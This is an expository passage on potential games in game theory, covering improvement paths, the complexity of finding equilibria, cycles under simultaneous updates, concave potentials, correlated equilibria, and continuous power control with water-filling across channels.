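In a finite game with an exact potential, every improvement path ends at an equilibrium. Monderer and Shapley call this the finite improvement property. Each move raises $P$ by the mover's gain, so the path never returns to an earlier profile. There are only finitely many profiles, so the path must stop, and it can stop only where no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

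This is a second proof that an equilibrium exists, and it also gives a way to find one. Each player needs to know only their own payoffs, and the players move one at a time. If the three drivers of the previous section all start on the ring road and switch only when it saves them time, they reach an equilibrium after two of them move to the bridge, one after the other.

It doesn't matter who moves next, or whether the mover picks its best strategy or just a better one. Many games without a potential have a weaker property, weak acyclicity, which Milchtaich (2026) studies in *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games*. A game is weakly acyclic if, from every profile, at least one improvement path leads to an equilibrium, though others may cycle. The previous section's game with three facilities is weakly acyclic, even though its two players can return to where they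 began after six profitable moves. At the start of that cycle, player 1 is at facility 3 and player 2 is at facility 2. If player 1 moves straight to facility 1, both players have their favourite facility and the process ends.

When strategies come from an interval, an improvement path need not end. A single player who receives $x$ for choosing $x$ from $[0,1]$ could move from 0 to ½, then to ¾, then to ⅞, and so on, gaining each time but never reaching 1. But if players move only when they gain more than some fixed $\varepsilon$, and $P$ is bounded above, the path must end, because each move raises $P$ by more than $\varepsilon$. It ends at an approximate equilibrium, where no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only their own strategy.

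### How long a path can be

Two phones with fifteen levels each have 225 profiles, so an improvement path has at most 224 moves. Ten such phones have $15^{10}$ profiles, about 577 billion, so the same argument gives a bound too large to be useful. If every profitable move gains at least some amount $\delta > 0$, a better bound on the number of moves is the range of $P$ divided by $\delta$. For the three drivers, the potential lies between −75 and −55 and all gains are multiples of 5, so no path has more than four moves.

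In some games the paths are long. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004), in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, studied congestion games with many players, described by their facilities and delays rather than by a full table of payoffs, where a computer could just check every cell. Finding an equilibrium of such a game is a local search for a profile whose potential no single player's change can improve. It belongs to a class called PLS (polynomial local search), made up of local search problems in which a computer can quickly find an improving step or confirm that there is none. They proved that finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete, which means that it is at least as hard as every other problem in the class.

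Their simplest construction starts from a logic puzzle with true-or-false variables and weighted clauses of three variables each. A clause fails if its three variables all have the same value. In the corresponding game, each variable is a player and each clause supplies two facilities, one for "true" and one for "false". A player who chooses "true" uses the "true" facility of every clause that contains its variable, and likewise for "false". A facility costs its users nothing if there are at most two of them, and costs each user the clause's weight if there are three. Rosenthal's potential, written for costs, is then the total weight of the failed clauses. An equilibrium is an assignment in which changing any one variable can't reduce that total, and finding one was already known to be PLS-complete.

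The same construction yields games with starting profiles from which every improvement path to an equilibrium has exponentially many moves, whatever order the players move in.

Sometimes one can optimise the potential directly, without following an improvement path. When all players travel through a network from the same origin to the same destination, Fabrikant and colleagues replace each road with parallel lanes that hold one player each. The first lane has the road's delay with one user, the second its delay with two, and so on. Because delays never fall with traffic, the routing with the smallest total lane delay fills the faster lanes first, and that total equals the potential. Standard algorithms find this routing quickly.

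Settling for an approximate equilibrium doesn't remove the difficulty in general. According to *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria*, it is PLS-complete to find a profile of a congestion game from which no player can cut its cost by a given factor. Fabrikant and colleagues note that an approximate optimum of the potential is easier to reach but need not be an approximate equilibrium. If a thousand drivers each have a delay of one minute that doesn't depend on traffic, the potential is a thousand minutes. An error of 1% in the potential is then ten minutes, ten times any driver's whole delay. The argument above for approximate equilibria needs an error that is small for a single player.

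*Decentralized Dynamics for Finite Opinion Games* (2013) gives another game in which best responses can take exponentially many steps. In that game, the largest weight is exponentially larger than the smallest, and an adversary chooses who moves next. The paper leaves open whether such long paths can also occur when players move in rotation or in random order. Finding an approximate mixed equilibrium of a potential game is complete for a different class, CLS, as Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games*. CLS contains the problems that are in both PLS and PPAD, the class associated with Nash equilibria in general games.

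### Moving at the same time

The finite improvement property assumes that players change strategies one at a time. In the game between two transmitters that can send or stay silent, the potential is 0 if both are silent, $t-c$ if one sends and $t-2c$ if both send. Suppose both are silent and switch to their best responses at the same time. Each expects the other to stay silent, so both send and both transmissions fail. The best response to a sender is silence, so both go silent in the next round. This cycle repeats forever, and they never reach either equilibrium, in which exactly one of them sends.

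With two players, the simultaneous process splits into two independent chains of choices. Player 1's choice in round 2 depends only on player 2's choice in round 1, which depends only on player 1's choice in round 0. The remaining choices form the other chain. Each chain is a sequence of best responses taken in turn, so in a finite potential game with unique best responses it ends at an equilibrium. If both chains end at the same equilibrium, the players settle there. If they end at different ones, the players alternate between two mismatched profiles, each combining player 1's strategy from one equilibrium with player 2's strategy from the other.

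In *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025) draw the potential of each profile independently at random. They show that two players with large enough strategy sets enter such a two-step cycle within 16 rounds with probability at least 99%. In simulations with three or more players, play usually reached an equilibrium, and did so more reliably as the strategy sets grew. Independent draws are a poor model of a real power-control game, where the potential is usually similar at neighbouring power levels.

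Cycles also occur with more players. *Resource Allocation Game on Social Networks* (2018) gives a five-player example in a game that always converges when players take turns. A cycle can occur even when the equilibrium is unique. For example, three Cournot firms with a price of $1-Q$, a unit cost of ½ and any output from 0 to 0.3 have only one equilibrium, in which each produces 0.125. If all three start at zero and respond simultaneously, each produces 0.25. The other two firms' output is then 0.5 for each firm, so the price can't exceed the unit cost, and each firm's best response is to return to zero.

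Taking turns avoids the cycles, but someone has to organise the turns. *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing* (2015) shows that if a game has at least two pure equilibria and unique best responses, some schedules of unsynchronised updates keep the players from ever settling.

### Equilibria that are not maximisers

Every maximiser of the potential is an equilibrium, but an equilibrium need not maximise the potential. The *Compendium* does not separate the two when it identifies the equilibrium with "the strategy that maximizes the potential function". In the following game, both players always receive the same payoff, so their common payoff is an exact potential.

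| | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The potential is highest at (A, A), where it is 2. At (B, B) it is only 1, but a player who switches alone gets 0, so (B, B) is an equilibrium too. Both players would gain if they switched together. An equilibrium only has to maximize the potential along each player's own direction, which in a table means having the highest potential in its row and in its column. The shortfall can be as large as we like, because (B, B) is still an equilibrium if we replace the 2 with, say, 1,000.

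An improvement path can end at either equilibrium. From (A, B), the players reach (A, A) if player 2 moves first and (B, B) if player 1 does. The finite improvement property therefore guarantees an equilibrium but not a maximiser of the potential. A later section describes methods for choosing between several equilibria.

The equilibria are also commonly called the local maxima of the potential, as in Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues' paper. This is correct if "local" means that no player can raise the potential by changing only their own strategy, however large the change, but not if "local" has its usual meaning in calculus. Suppose a single player picks $x$ from $[-2,3]$ and receives $x^3-3x$. The payoff has a local maximum of 2 at $x=-1$, but this is not an equilibrium because the player can switch to $x=3$ and receive 18.

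The distinction also depends on the kind of potential. Milchtaich (2017), in *Priority Rules, Potentials and Weak Potentials in Weakly Acyclic Games*, builds a generalised ordinal potential for any finite game without improvement cycles. Its value at a profile is minus the length of the longest improvement path that starts there. This is zero at every equilibrium and negative everywhere else, so every equilibrium maximises it. In the table above it is 0 at both equilibria and −1 in the other two cells. An exact potential is unique up to a constant, so every exact potential for this game is higher at (A, A) than at (B, B).

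If the strategy sets are intervals and the potential is concave and smooth, every equilibrium maximises the potential, as Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić (2026) note in *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization*. The next section explains why.

### Potential and total payoff

In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, the potential is highest where both players receive 1, not where both receive 6. The split of each payoff into $P(s)+W_i(s_{-i})$ explains this. Adding up the payoffs of all $n$ players gives

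$$\sum_i u_i(s)=n\,P(s)+\sum_i W_i(s_{-i}).$$

The second sum doesn't affect either player's decision, but it is part of the total payoff. The total is $2\times4-3-3=2$ at (D, D) and $2\times0+6+6=12$ at (C, C). If we removed the $W_i$ and gave both players the potential as their payoff, each would receive 4 at (D, D) and 0 at (C, C). (D, D) would still be the equilibrium, but it would also be the best outcome for both players. Fabrikant and colleagues accordingly write that Rosenthal's potential has "no intuitive interpretation as 'social welfare'".

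*Some coordination problems are harder than others* (2023) distinguishes three profiles in such games: the one with the highest total payoff, the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, and the one with the highest potential. All three can differ, as they do if we add to the table above a third strategy, C, that is never worth playing, and give each player a bonus of 3 if the other plays B and 10 if the other plays C.

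| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2, 2 (P = 2) | 3, 0 (P = 0) | 9, −1 (P = −1) |
| B | 0, 3 (P = 0) | 4, 4 (P = 1) | 9, 2 (P = −1) |
| C | −1, 9 (P = −1) | 2, 9 (P = −1) | 8, 8 (P = −2) |

The total payoff is highest at (C, C), where it is 16, but either player would gain by switching strategy alone. The equilibria are (A, A) and (B, B). The potential is higher at (A, A), but the players receive a total of 4 there and 8 at (B, B). Steering them to the potential maximiser would therefore halve their total payoff compared with the other equilibrium.

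Engineers who design the payoffs can avoid this conflict. Yamamoto describes a rule that sets each player's payoff to its marginal contribution, which is the value of some overall objective minus the value it would have if that player were absent. The subtracted value doesn't depend on the player's own choice, so it is a $W_i$, and the objective is an exact potential. If the objective is the network's total data rate, the potential maximiser also has the highest total rate. But each device must then know how its choice affects the others, which usually means exchanging measurements. And the players can still settle at an equilibrium that does not maximise the objective, as at (B, B) in the first table.

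## When every equilibrium maximises the potential

In the coordination game with payoffs of 2 and 1, the players can get stuck at (B, B), an equilibrium that doesn't maximise the potential. But if each player's strategy set is an interval and the potential is concave and differentiable, every equilibrium maximises the potential.

A potential $P$ is concave if, for any two profiles $x$ and $y$ and any $t$ between 0 and 1,

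$$P\big((1-t)x+ty\big)\ \ge\ (1-t)P(x)+tP(y).$$

The profile on the left lies a fraction $t$ of the way from $x$ to $y$, with every player moving at once. $P$ is strictly concave if the inequality is strict whenever $x\neq y$ and $0<t<1$.

If each player's strategy set is an interval and the game has a concave, differentiable exact potential, then a profile is an equilibrium if and only if it maximises the potential. If the potential is strictly concave, there is at most one equilibrium. *Discrete Concavity for Potential Games* (Ui, 2006) traces the result to Roy Radner's 1962 work on teams and Abraham Neyman's 1997 work on correlated equilibrium.

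### The proof

We showed in the previous section that every maximiser is an equilibrium. For the converse, let $x$ be an equilibrium and $y$ any other profile. We have to show that $P(y)\le P(x)$.

Because player $i$'s strategies form an interval, the player can move a small fraction $t$ of the way from $x_i$ to $y_i$ while the others stay put. This move brings no gain, since $x$ is an equilibrium, so it doesn't raise $P$. Dividing the change in $P$ by $t$ and letting $t$ shrink to zero gives

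$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial x_i}(x)\,(y_i-x_i)\le 0 .$$

If $x_i$ is inside the interval, $y_i$ can be on either side of $x_i$, so the derivative must be zero. At the upper end the derivative can be positive, because the player can't go higher.

Now let all the players move towards $y$ together. For a differentiable function, the initial rate of change in any direction is the sum of the contributions from the separate coordinates. The joint move therefore starts at the rate

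$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial P}{\partial x_i}(x)\,(y_i-x_i)\le 0 .$$

So far this only concerns small moves. Concavity extends it to large ones. Rearranging the definition gives

$$\frac{P(x+t(y-x))-P(x)}{t}\ \ge\ P(y)-P(x)$$

for every $t$ between 0 and 1. As $t$ shrinks, the left side tends to the sum above, which is at most zero. Hence $P(y)\le P(x)$, and $x$ maximises the potential.

A strictly concave $P$ has at most one maximiser. If two different profiles both maximised $P$, their midpoint would also be a profile, because the strategy sets are intervals, and $P$ would be higher there. Strict concavity doesn't guarantee that a maximiser exists. For example, a single player who chooses a positive number $x$ and receives $-1/x$ has a strictly concave payoff but no equilibrium. If the intervals are closed and bounded, there is exactly one equilibrium.

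If $P$ is concave but not strictly concave, the equilibria can form a segment. Suppose two people each put in an effort between 0 and 1, and each loses $(x_1+x_2-1)^2$. Every pair of efforts that sums to 1 is an equilibrium. If each person also receives a bonus equal to the other's effort, the equilibria stay the same and still all have equal potential, but each person prefers those in which the other does more.

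The same argument works when strategies are vectors from convex sets. It also works for a best-response potential, because the first step only needs $x_i$ to maximise $P$ over player $i$'s own strategies. A version also holds for games with very large populations, where each member's effect on the whole is negligible. *Potential in Population Games* (Milchtaich, 2024) shows that even a local maximum of the potential is an equilibrium in these games. With a concave potential, every equilibrium is a global maximum.

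### What the assumptions rule out

Concavity has to hold for joint moves, not only for each player's payoff in that player's own strategy. Suppose two players choose numbers from $[-1,1]$ and both receive $kx_1x_2-x_1^2-x_2^2$, which is also the potential. For every $k$, this is concave in each player's own number and $(0,0)$ is an equilibrium. If both players move from 0 to the same nonzero number $s$, the potential changes from 0 to $(k-2)s^2$. With $k=1$ the potential falls, and $(0,0)$ is the maximiser. With $k=3$ it rises, reaching 1 at $(1,1)$, because the gain from matching outweighs the penalty for moving away from zero.

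One can check joint concavity from the payoffs, without finding the potential. Consider the matrix with $\partial^2u_i/\partial x_i\partial x_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$. As Ui (2008) notes in *Correlated equilibrium and concave games*, if this matrix is symmetric at every profile, it is the matrix of second derivatives of the potential. The cross-derivative test for a potential therefore also gives the matrix needed to check concavity. The potential is concave if this matrix is negative semidefinite everywhere, and strictly concave if it is negative definite everywhere.

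In the linear Cournot game with $n$ firms, the potential is

$$P=aQ-\frac b2\Big(Q^2+\sum_i q_i^2\Big)-\sum_i c_i(q_i),$$

which is strictly concave if the costs are linear or convex. The game therefore has at most one equilibrium, however many firms there are.

The theorem fails without differentiability. Suppose both players choose from $[0,1]$ and receive $\min(x_1,x_2)$. This common payoff is an exact potential, and it is concave. If $x_1=x_2$, a player who goes higher gains nothing and a player who goes lower loses, so every such profile is an equilibrium. Only $(1,1)$ maximises the potential. At $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, the potential stays the same if one player moves up alone, but it rises at rate 1 if both move up together. The separate rates don't add up to the joint rate because the potential has a kink along the line $x_1=x_2$.

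Smoothing the kink removes the extra equilibria, although they leave a trace. Replace the minimum with

$$-\tfrac1k\log\big(e^{-kx_1}+e^{-kx_2}\big),$$

which is concave, differentiable and close to the minimum when $k$ is large. Each player now always gains by going higher, so $(1,1)$ is the only equilibrium. But with $k=100$, neither player can gain more than 0.007 by leaving $(0,0)$ alone, whereas together they could gain 1. An approximate equilibrium can thus be far below the maximum even when the theorem applies.

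The proof gives a bound if we stop at a suitable small $t$ instead of letting it go to zero. Suppose the intervals have length at most $D$ and the second derivative of each player's payoff in its own strategy is at least $-L$. If no player can gain more than a small $\varepsilon$ by changing only its own strategy, the potential is within $nD\sqrt{2L\varepsilon}$ of its maximum. For two Cournot firms with outputs between 0 and 1, a price of $1-Q$ and linear costs, $L=2$, so $\varepsilon=0.0001$ puts the potential within 0.04 of the maximum. In the smoothed game $L=25$, and the bound is about 1.18, which is too large to be useful.

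Kinks are harmless if they come from terms that each depend on only one player's strategy. Such a term affects only that player's rate of change, so the potential's rate of change in any direction is still the sum of the players' individual rates. For example, suppose two firms face a price of $1-Q$ and can each produce 0.3 for free, but pay 0.2 per unit beyond that. At $(0.3,0.3)$, producing more would raise a firm's revenue at rate 0.1 and its cost at rate 0.2, while producing less would lose revenue at rate 0.1. Neither firm gains by moving away from the kink, and this is the only equilibrium.

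The theorem also needs each player's options to be independent of what the others choose. Suppose two players must keep $x_1+x_2\le 1$ and both receive $2x_1+x_2$. At $(0,1)$ neither can go higher without breaking the limit, and neither wants to go lower. The potential is 1 there and 2 at $(1,0)$. To get from one to the other, player 2 has to give up some of the shared limit so that player 1 can use it, and no single player's move does both. Economists call resting points of this kind generalised Nash equilibria. (The other way to lose the theorem is to restrict the players to finite lists of strategies, which a later section covers.)

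### From teams to electricity markets

Radner studied teams, whose members share one payoff but have different information. A team's strategy is person-by-person optimal if no member can improve the expected result by changing only their own rule for acting on what they see. Such a strategy is an equilibrium of a game with a common payoff. According to *A Class of Team Problems with Discrete Action Spaces* (de Waal and van Schuppen, 2000), Radner proved that a strategy is optimal for the team if it satisfies the first-order conditions, the cost is convex in the decisions, and the expected cost stays finite near that strategy.

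De Waal and van Schuppen give an example in which team members have different information. There are three equally likely states. Member 1 can't tell state 1 from state 2, and member 2 can't tell state 2 from state 3. Each member therefore needs two decisions, one for each thing they might observe, so a team strategy consists of four numbers. The expected cost is the average of the costs in the three states. If the decisions can be any real numbers and each state's cost is convex and differentiable, so is the average, and the earlier argument applies with a two-number strategy for each member. De Waal and van Schuppen restrict decisions to whole numbers, so they need a different condition in place of convexity.

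Exact potential games reduce to Radner's case without uncertainty, because giving every player the potential as payoff leaves the equilibria unchanged. One can check whether a team's strategy is optimal by looking at one member at a time, and find an equilibrium of a potential game by solving a concave maximisation problem.

Como, Fagnani and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibria in Network-Constrained Markets with a System Operator*, use this for markets joined by lines of limited capacity, as in an electricity grid. Producers choose how much to sell in each market. A system operator, who is also a player, moves the good between markets to maximise welfare, here the value to consumers minus the cost of production. If the price in each market $j$ falls linearly, with slope $\beta_j$, the game has the exact potential

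$$P=\text{welfare}-\sum_{i,j}\frac{\beta_j}{2}x_{ij}^2,$$

where $x_{ij}$ is what producer $i$ sells in market $j$. The subtracted term reflects market power: when a producer sells one more unit, it loses $\beta_jx_{ij}$ on the units it was already selling there, and so it holds back. The potential is concave when the producers' costs are convex, and the equilibria are exactly its maximisers. Production and net deliveries are the same at all of them, though the operator may be able to route the flows in different ways. Como and colleagues also prove the result for production costs with kinks, which is possible because each cost depends on one producer's quantities.

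In one of their examples, a single producer serves two markets with prices $1-z_1$ and $2-2z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the amounts consumed, and selling $x_1$ and $x_2$ costs $x_1^2+x_2^2$. If the line between the markets can carry at least 0.28, the operator sends 0.28 to the second market and both prices are 0.96. If it can carry only 0.1, the operator fills it, and the price is 0.825 in the first market and 1.2 in the second.

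The capacity limits apply only to the operator's own choice, so each player's options don't depend on what the others choose. Requiring consumption to be non-negative would remove this independence, because consumption depends on the choices of both the producers and the operator. Como and colleagues leave that constraint out to avoid generalised equilibria, and give conditions under which consumption is non-negative anyway. They then apply the model to data from the Italian day-ahead electricity market.

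### Correlated equilibria

Players may also coordinate through a signal. Suppose a mediator draws a strategy profile from a probability distribution that everyone knows, and privately tells each player their own part of it. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium, a concept due to Robert Aumann, if no player can gain on average by deviating from the mediator's recommendation. A pure equilibrium is the special case in which the mediator always draws the same profile, and a mixed equilibrium is the case in which the mediator draws each player's strategy independently of the others'.

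Correlated equilibria can reach results that pure equilibria can't. Suppose two drivers meet at a narrow bridge.

| | Wait | Go |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Go | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The pure equilibria are the two cells in which one driver goes, with a total payoff of 9. Suppose the mediator chooses each of the three cells other than (Go, Go) with probability ⅓. A driver told to wait knows that the other is equally likely to wait or go, and so expects 4 from waiting and 3.5 from going. A driver told to go knows that the other is waiting, and so gets 7 from going and 6 from waiting. Both follow the advice, and the average total payoff is 10. The game has an exact potential, yet the mediator chooses (Wait, Wait), which isn't an equilibrium, a third of the time.

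Neyman (1997) proved in *Correlated equilibrium and potential games* that if the strategy sets are convex, the payoffs are bounded and the potential is smooth and concave, every correlated equilibrium is a mixture of potential maximisers. Mixed Nash equilibria are correlated equilibria, so they too put probability only on maximisers. If the potential is also strictly concave and the strategy sets are compact, the only correlated equilibrium puts all the probability on the unique maximiser.

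When a maximiser $x^*$ exists, an argument in Ui's 2008 paper shows why a correlated equilibrium recommends only maximisers of $P$. Suppose the mediator sometimes recommends a profile $x$ that doesn't maximise $P$. Each player can move a small fraction of the way from the recommended strategy to $x_i^*$, knowing only their own recommendation. By concavity, the players' initial rates of gain from these moves sum to at least $P(x^*)-P(x)$, which is positive if $x$ doesn't maximise $P$ and zero if it does. The sum is therefore positive on average over all recommendations, so at least one player gains on average from a small enough move, and the distribution isn't a correlated equilibrium.

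The result depends on players being able to react to the mediator's recommendation. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player decides whether to follow the recommendation before hearing it. *Improving Nash by coarse correlation* (2014) studies symmetric two-player quadratic games with concave potentials, and finds that these equilibria can give both players higher payoffs than the Nash equilibrium.

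For instance, let each player choose from $[-1,1]$ and receive $1.5\,x_1x_2-x_i^2$. The potential is strictly concave, and the only equilibrium is $(0,0)$, where each player receives 0. Suppose a mediator tosses a coin and announces either 1 to both players or −1 to both. If both follow the advice, each receives 0.5. A player who opts out beforehand and plays a fixed number $d$ expects $-d^2$, since the other player's number averages zero, so both sign up. But a player who hears "1" and can still change their mind does better by playing 0.75, so the scheme isn't a correlated equilibrium.

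Strict concavity of a potential is a special case of a condition that J. B. Rosen used in 1965 to prove uniqueness in games that may have no potential. It requires that, for any two different profiles $x$ and $y$,

$$\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_i}(x)-\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_i}(y)\right)(x_i-y_i)<0 .$$

Ui shows that a smooth potential game satisfies this condition exactly when its potential is strictly concave, and that with compact strategy sets the condition guarantees exactly one correlated equilibrium. Matching pennies on the interval narrowly fails the condition, because the sum is always zero and it needs to be negative. That game has only one pure equilibrium, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, but the players are also in equilibrium when each chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability. If we subtract a small multiple of $(x-\tfrac12)^2$ from player 1's payoff and of $(y-\tfrac12)^2$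 from player 2's, the sum becomes negative. The game still has no exact potential, but $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ is now its only equilibrium, whether pure, mixed or correlated.

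## Power control with continuous power as a potential game

The theorem on concave potentials applies to a common model of power control, in which several transmitters send to one receiver, as phones do to a base station. Transmitter $i$ chooses a power $p_i$ between 0 and a maximum. The receiver picks up $g_ip_i$ from it, where $g_i$ is the gain, along with noise $n$. The transmitter's payoff is the logarithm of one plus its SINR, minus a price $c_i$ for each unit of power:

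$$u_i=\log\left(1+\frac{g_ip_i}{n+\sum_{j\ne i}g_jp_j}\right)-c_ip_i .$$

Logarithms here are natural. The first term represents the data rate because, by Shannon's formula, the highest reliable rate over a noisy channel is proportional to $\log(1+\text{SINR})$. The price can be a real charge or represent battery drain.

### One receiver

Let $T=n+\sum_jg_jp_j$ be everything the receiver picks up, noise included. The noise and interference that transmitter $i$ faces are then $T-g_ip_i$, so one plus its SINR is $T/(T-g_ip_i)$, and

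$$u_i=\log T-c_ip_i-\log(T-g_ip_i).$$

The quantity $T-g_ip_i$ doesn't depend on $p_i$, so transmitter $i$ has no influence on the last term. An exact potential is therefore

$$P(p)=\log\Big(n+\sum_jg_jp_j\Big)-\sum_jc_jp_j .$$

When only transmitter $i$ changes its power, the other price terms stay constant, and $P$ and $u_i$ change by the same amount. Yamamoto credits this potential to Fattahi and Paganini, who allow any convex, non-decreasing cost instead of a fixed price per unit of power.

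The first part of $P$ is, up to the constant $\log n$, the highest total rate the transmitters could achieve at those powers if the receiver decoded their signals one after another and subtracted each before decoding the next. In the game, the receiver doesn't subtract signals, and each transmitter's signal is noise to the others.

$P$ is concave, because $T$ is linear in the powers, the logarithm is concave and the price terms are linear. So the equilibria are exactly the maximisers of $P$, and at least one exists. But $P$ is not strictly concave, because if one transmitter lowers its received power and another raises its own by the same amount, $T$ stays the same and $P$ changes linearly. Yamamoto calls the potential strictly concave and concludes that the equilibrium is unique. This is right if all the costs, or all but one, are strictly convex, but not for per-unit prices, which his condition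 also allows.

With such prices, uniqueness depends on the price-to-gain ratios $c_i/g_i$. Transmitter $i$'s marginal payoff is $g_i/T-c_i$, which is positive when $T$ is below $g_i/c_i$, so $g_i/c_i$ is its target for $T$, regardless of which transmitters supply the power. All equilibria have the same $T$, since the midpoint of two maximisers with different values of $T$ would have a higher potential. At that $T$, transmitters with higher targets use full power, those with lower targets use zero power, and only a transmitter whose target equals $T$ can use an intermediate power. If all the ratios differ, at most one transmitter has that target, and its power must supply the rest of $T$, so there is exactly one equilibrium.

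We can find the equilibrium by ranking the transmitters by target and switching them on at full power, highest target first, until the next one would push $T$ past its own target. That one raises its power only until $T$ reaches its target, or stays silent if $T$ is already there, and the rest stay silent. When all transmitters pay the same price, those with the highest gains go first, so a phone at the edge of the cell may send nothing. An operator could offset this by charging each phone in proportion to its gain, but then all the targets are equal and the equilibrium is no longer unique.

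### An example with two transmitters

Suppose both gains and the noise are 1, the penalty per unit of power is 0.2 for player 1 and 0.25 for player 2, and both choose powers from 0 to 4. The targets for $T$ are then 5 and 4, respectively. Since $T=1+p_1+p_2$, player 1's best response brings the total power to 4. Player 2's best response brings it to 3, or is zero power if player 1 already uses more than 3.

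If player 2 sends positive power at an equilibrium, the total is 3. Player 1 then sends less than 3, so it can raise its power and gains by doing so. Player 2 must therefore send zero power, and player 1 sends 4, so the only equilibrium is $(4,0)$.

Suppose the players start at $(0,4)$ and take turns playing best responses, with player 2 first.

| Mover | Powers after the move | Total power | Potential |
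| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | (0, 4) | 4 | 0.609 |
| Player 2 | (0, 3) | 3 | 0.636 |
| Player 1 | (1, 3) | 4 | 0.659 |
| Player 2 | (1, 2) | 3 | 0.686 |
| Player 1 | (2, 2) | 4 | 0.709 |
| Player 2 | (2, 1) | 3 | 0.736 |
| Player 1 | (3, 1) | 4 | 0.759 |
| Player 2 | (3, 0) | 3 | 0.786 |
| Player 1 | (4, 0) | 4 | 0.809 |

If player 1 goes first, its first turn changes nothing, because a total of 4 is already optimal for it. Each pair of moves transfers one unit of power from player 2 to player 1 and raises the potential by 0.05, the difference between the prices. A smaller difference slows the process. With prices of 0.2 and 0.201, each pair of moves transfers only about 0.025 units, and the same total transfer takes 161 pairs.

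At $(4,0)$ player 1 receives 0.809 and player 2 receives nothing, but their total payoff is the highest possible. Without subtraction at the receiver, the transmitters' total rate is at most $\log(T/n)$, with equality only when at most one transmits. Because the noise is 1 here, the total payoff never exceeds the potential, and at $(4,0)$ it equals the potential's maximum.

If both players' price is 0.2, both targets are 5, and every pair of powers that adds up to 4 is an equilibrium. The potential is 0.809 at all of them, but the players' total payoff is 0.809 at $(4,0)$ and only 0.222 at $(2,2)$, where each player receives 0.111. Best-response updates now stop after one move, and the split depends on who moves first. From $(1,1)$, the players end at $(3,1)$ if player 1 moves first and at $(1,3)$ if player 2 does.

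A strictly convex cost makes the equilibrium unique. If each player's cost is $0.05\,p_i^2$ instead of $0.2\,p_i$, the marginal cost at a power of 2 is still 0.2, but it rises with power, and $(2,2)$ is the only equilibrium. A later section revisits the example with prices 0.2 and 0.25, with powers chosen from a finite list.

### Dividing power among several channels

Many systems give each transmitter several channels that don't interfere with one another, for instance separate frequency bands. Transmitter $k$ then chooses a power $p_{ks}\ge0$ for each channel $s$, and a budget on the sum of these powers takes the place of the price. Its payoff is the sum over channels of $b_s\log(1+\text{SINR}_{ks})$, where $b_s$ is the channel's bandwidth. The argument for one receiver works for each channel separately, and adding up the results gives the exact potential

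$$P(p)=\sum_sb_s\log\Big(n_s+\sum_kg_{ks}p_{ks}\Big),$$

which Perlaza, Lasaulce and Debbah (2011), in *Equilibria of Channel Selection Games in Parallel Multiple Access Channels*, use to study this game. The channels may lead to different receivers, as long as each channel has only one. $P$ is concave, and each budget limits only one transmitter's own powers, so the equilibria are again the maximisers of $P$.

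The best response follows a rule called water-filling. With $[x]^+$ for $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise,

$$p_{ks}=\left[\frac{b_s}{\beta_k}-\frac{n_s+\sum_{j\ne k}g_{js}p_{js}}{g_{ks}}\right]^+,$$

where $\beta_k$ is the number that makes the powers add up to the budget. The rule equalises the marginal payoff across all the channels in use and leaves out channels where even the first bit of power would earn less.

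If the bandwidths are equal, the transmitter allocates its power budget like water poured into a vessel with an uneven floor. The floor's height in each channel is the noise plus interference divided by the transmitter's gain. With floor heights of 1 and 3 and a budget of 4, the water rises to 4 and the powers are 3 and 1. If another transmitter's interference raises the first floor to 3, the water rises to 5 and the powers become 2 and 2. With the original floors and a budget of 1, the water rises only to 2, and the second channel gets no power.

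The potential is usually not strictly concave here either. It stays constant when the transmitters rearrange their powers without changing the total received power on any channel. This condition gives one equation per channel, and the budgets add one per transmitter. With three transmitters and four channels, there are 12 powers and only seven equations, so many such rearrangements are possible. Even so, Mertikopoulos, Belmega and colleagues show in *Distributed Learning Policies for Power Allocation in Multiple Access Channels* that the equilibrium is unique with probability one if the channel gains are drawn from a continuous distribution.

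Their proof concerns which transmitters use which channels, and we can complete it as follows. All equilibria have the same received total $T_s$ (including noise) on each channel, for the reason given above. These totals determine which channels transmitter $k$ can use, namely those where its marginal payoff $b_sg_{ks}/T_s$ is highest. We then draw a line from each transmitter to each channel it can use.

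If transmitters 1 and 2 can both use channels A and B, the lines form a loop, and $g_{1A}/g_{1B}$ and $g_{2A}/g_{2B}$ both equal $(T_A/b_A)/(T_B/b_B)$. For randomly drawn gains, these two ratios are equal with probability zero, and longer loops need similar coincidences. If there are no loops, some transmitter or channel has only one line. A transmitter with one line uses its whole power budget there, and a channel with one line gets all its missing power from one transmitter. Either way, the power on that line has only one possible value. Removing the line and repeating the argument determines the power on every line.

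The argument also shows that the equilibrium is sparse. A pattern without loops has fewer lines than transmitters and channels combined, so if 30 transmitters share 20 channels, at most 49 of the 600 possible powers are positive. Rearrangements that leave the potential unchanged would make some of the zero powers negative, so they don't produce other equilibria.

Exact symmetry is one of the exceptions. If two transmitters each have a budget of 1, and all gains, noises and bandwidths are 1, then every allocation that puts a total power of 1 on each channel is an equilibrium. Each transmitter receives $\log2\approx0.69$ if they use different channels and about 0.58 if both split their power evenly.

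Mertikopoulos and colleagues note that the usual sufficient condition for uniqueness in games with interference, that a certain matrix of gains has spectral radius below one, almost surely fails in this model. The potential can still be used to prove uniqueness, but the result depends on each transmitter being free to divide its power. According to Perlaza and colleagues, uniqueness can fail when each transmitter has to put all its power on one channel.

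### How fast the transmitters get there

Water-filling requires a transmitter to solve for its whole allocation at each step. Mertikopoulos and colleagues study a simpler rule from evolutionary game theory, the replicator dynamics. Each transmitter moves power towards the channels where its marginal payoff is above its own average, at a rate proportional to the power already there:

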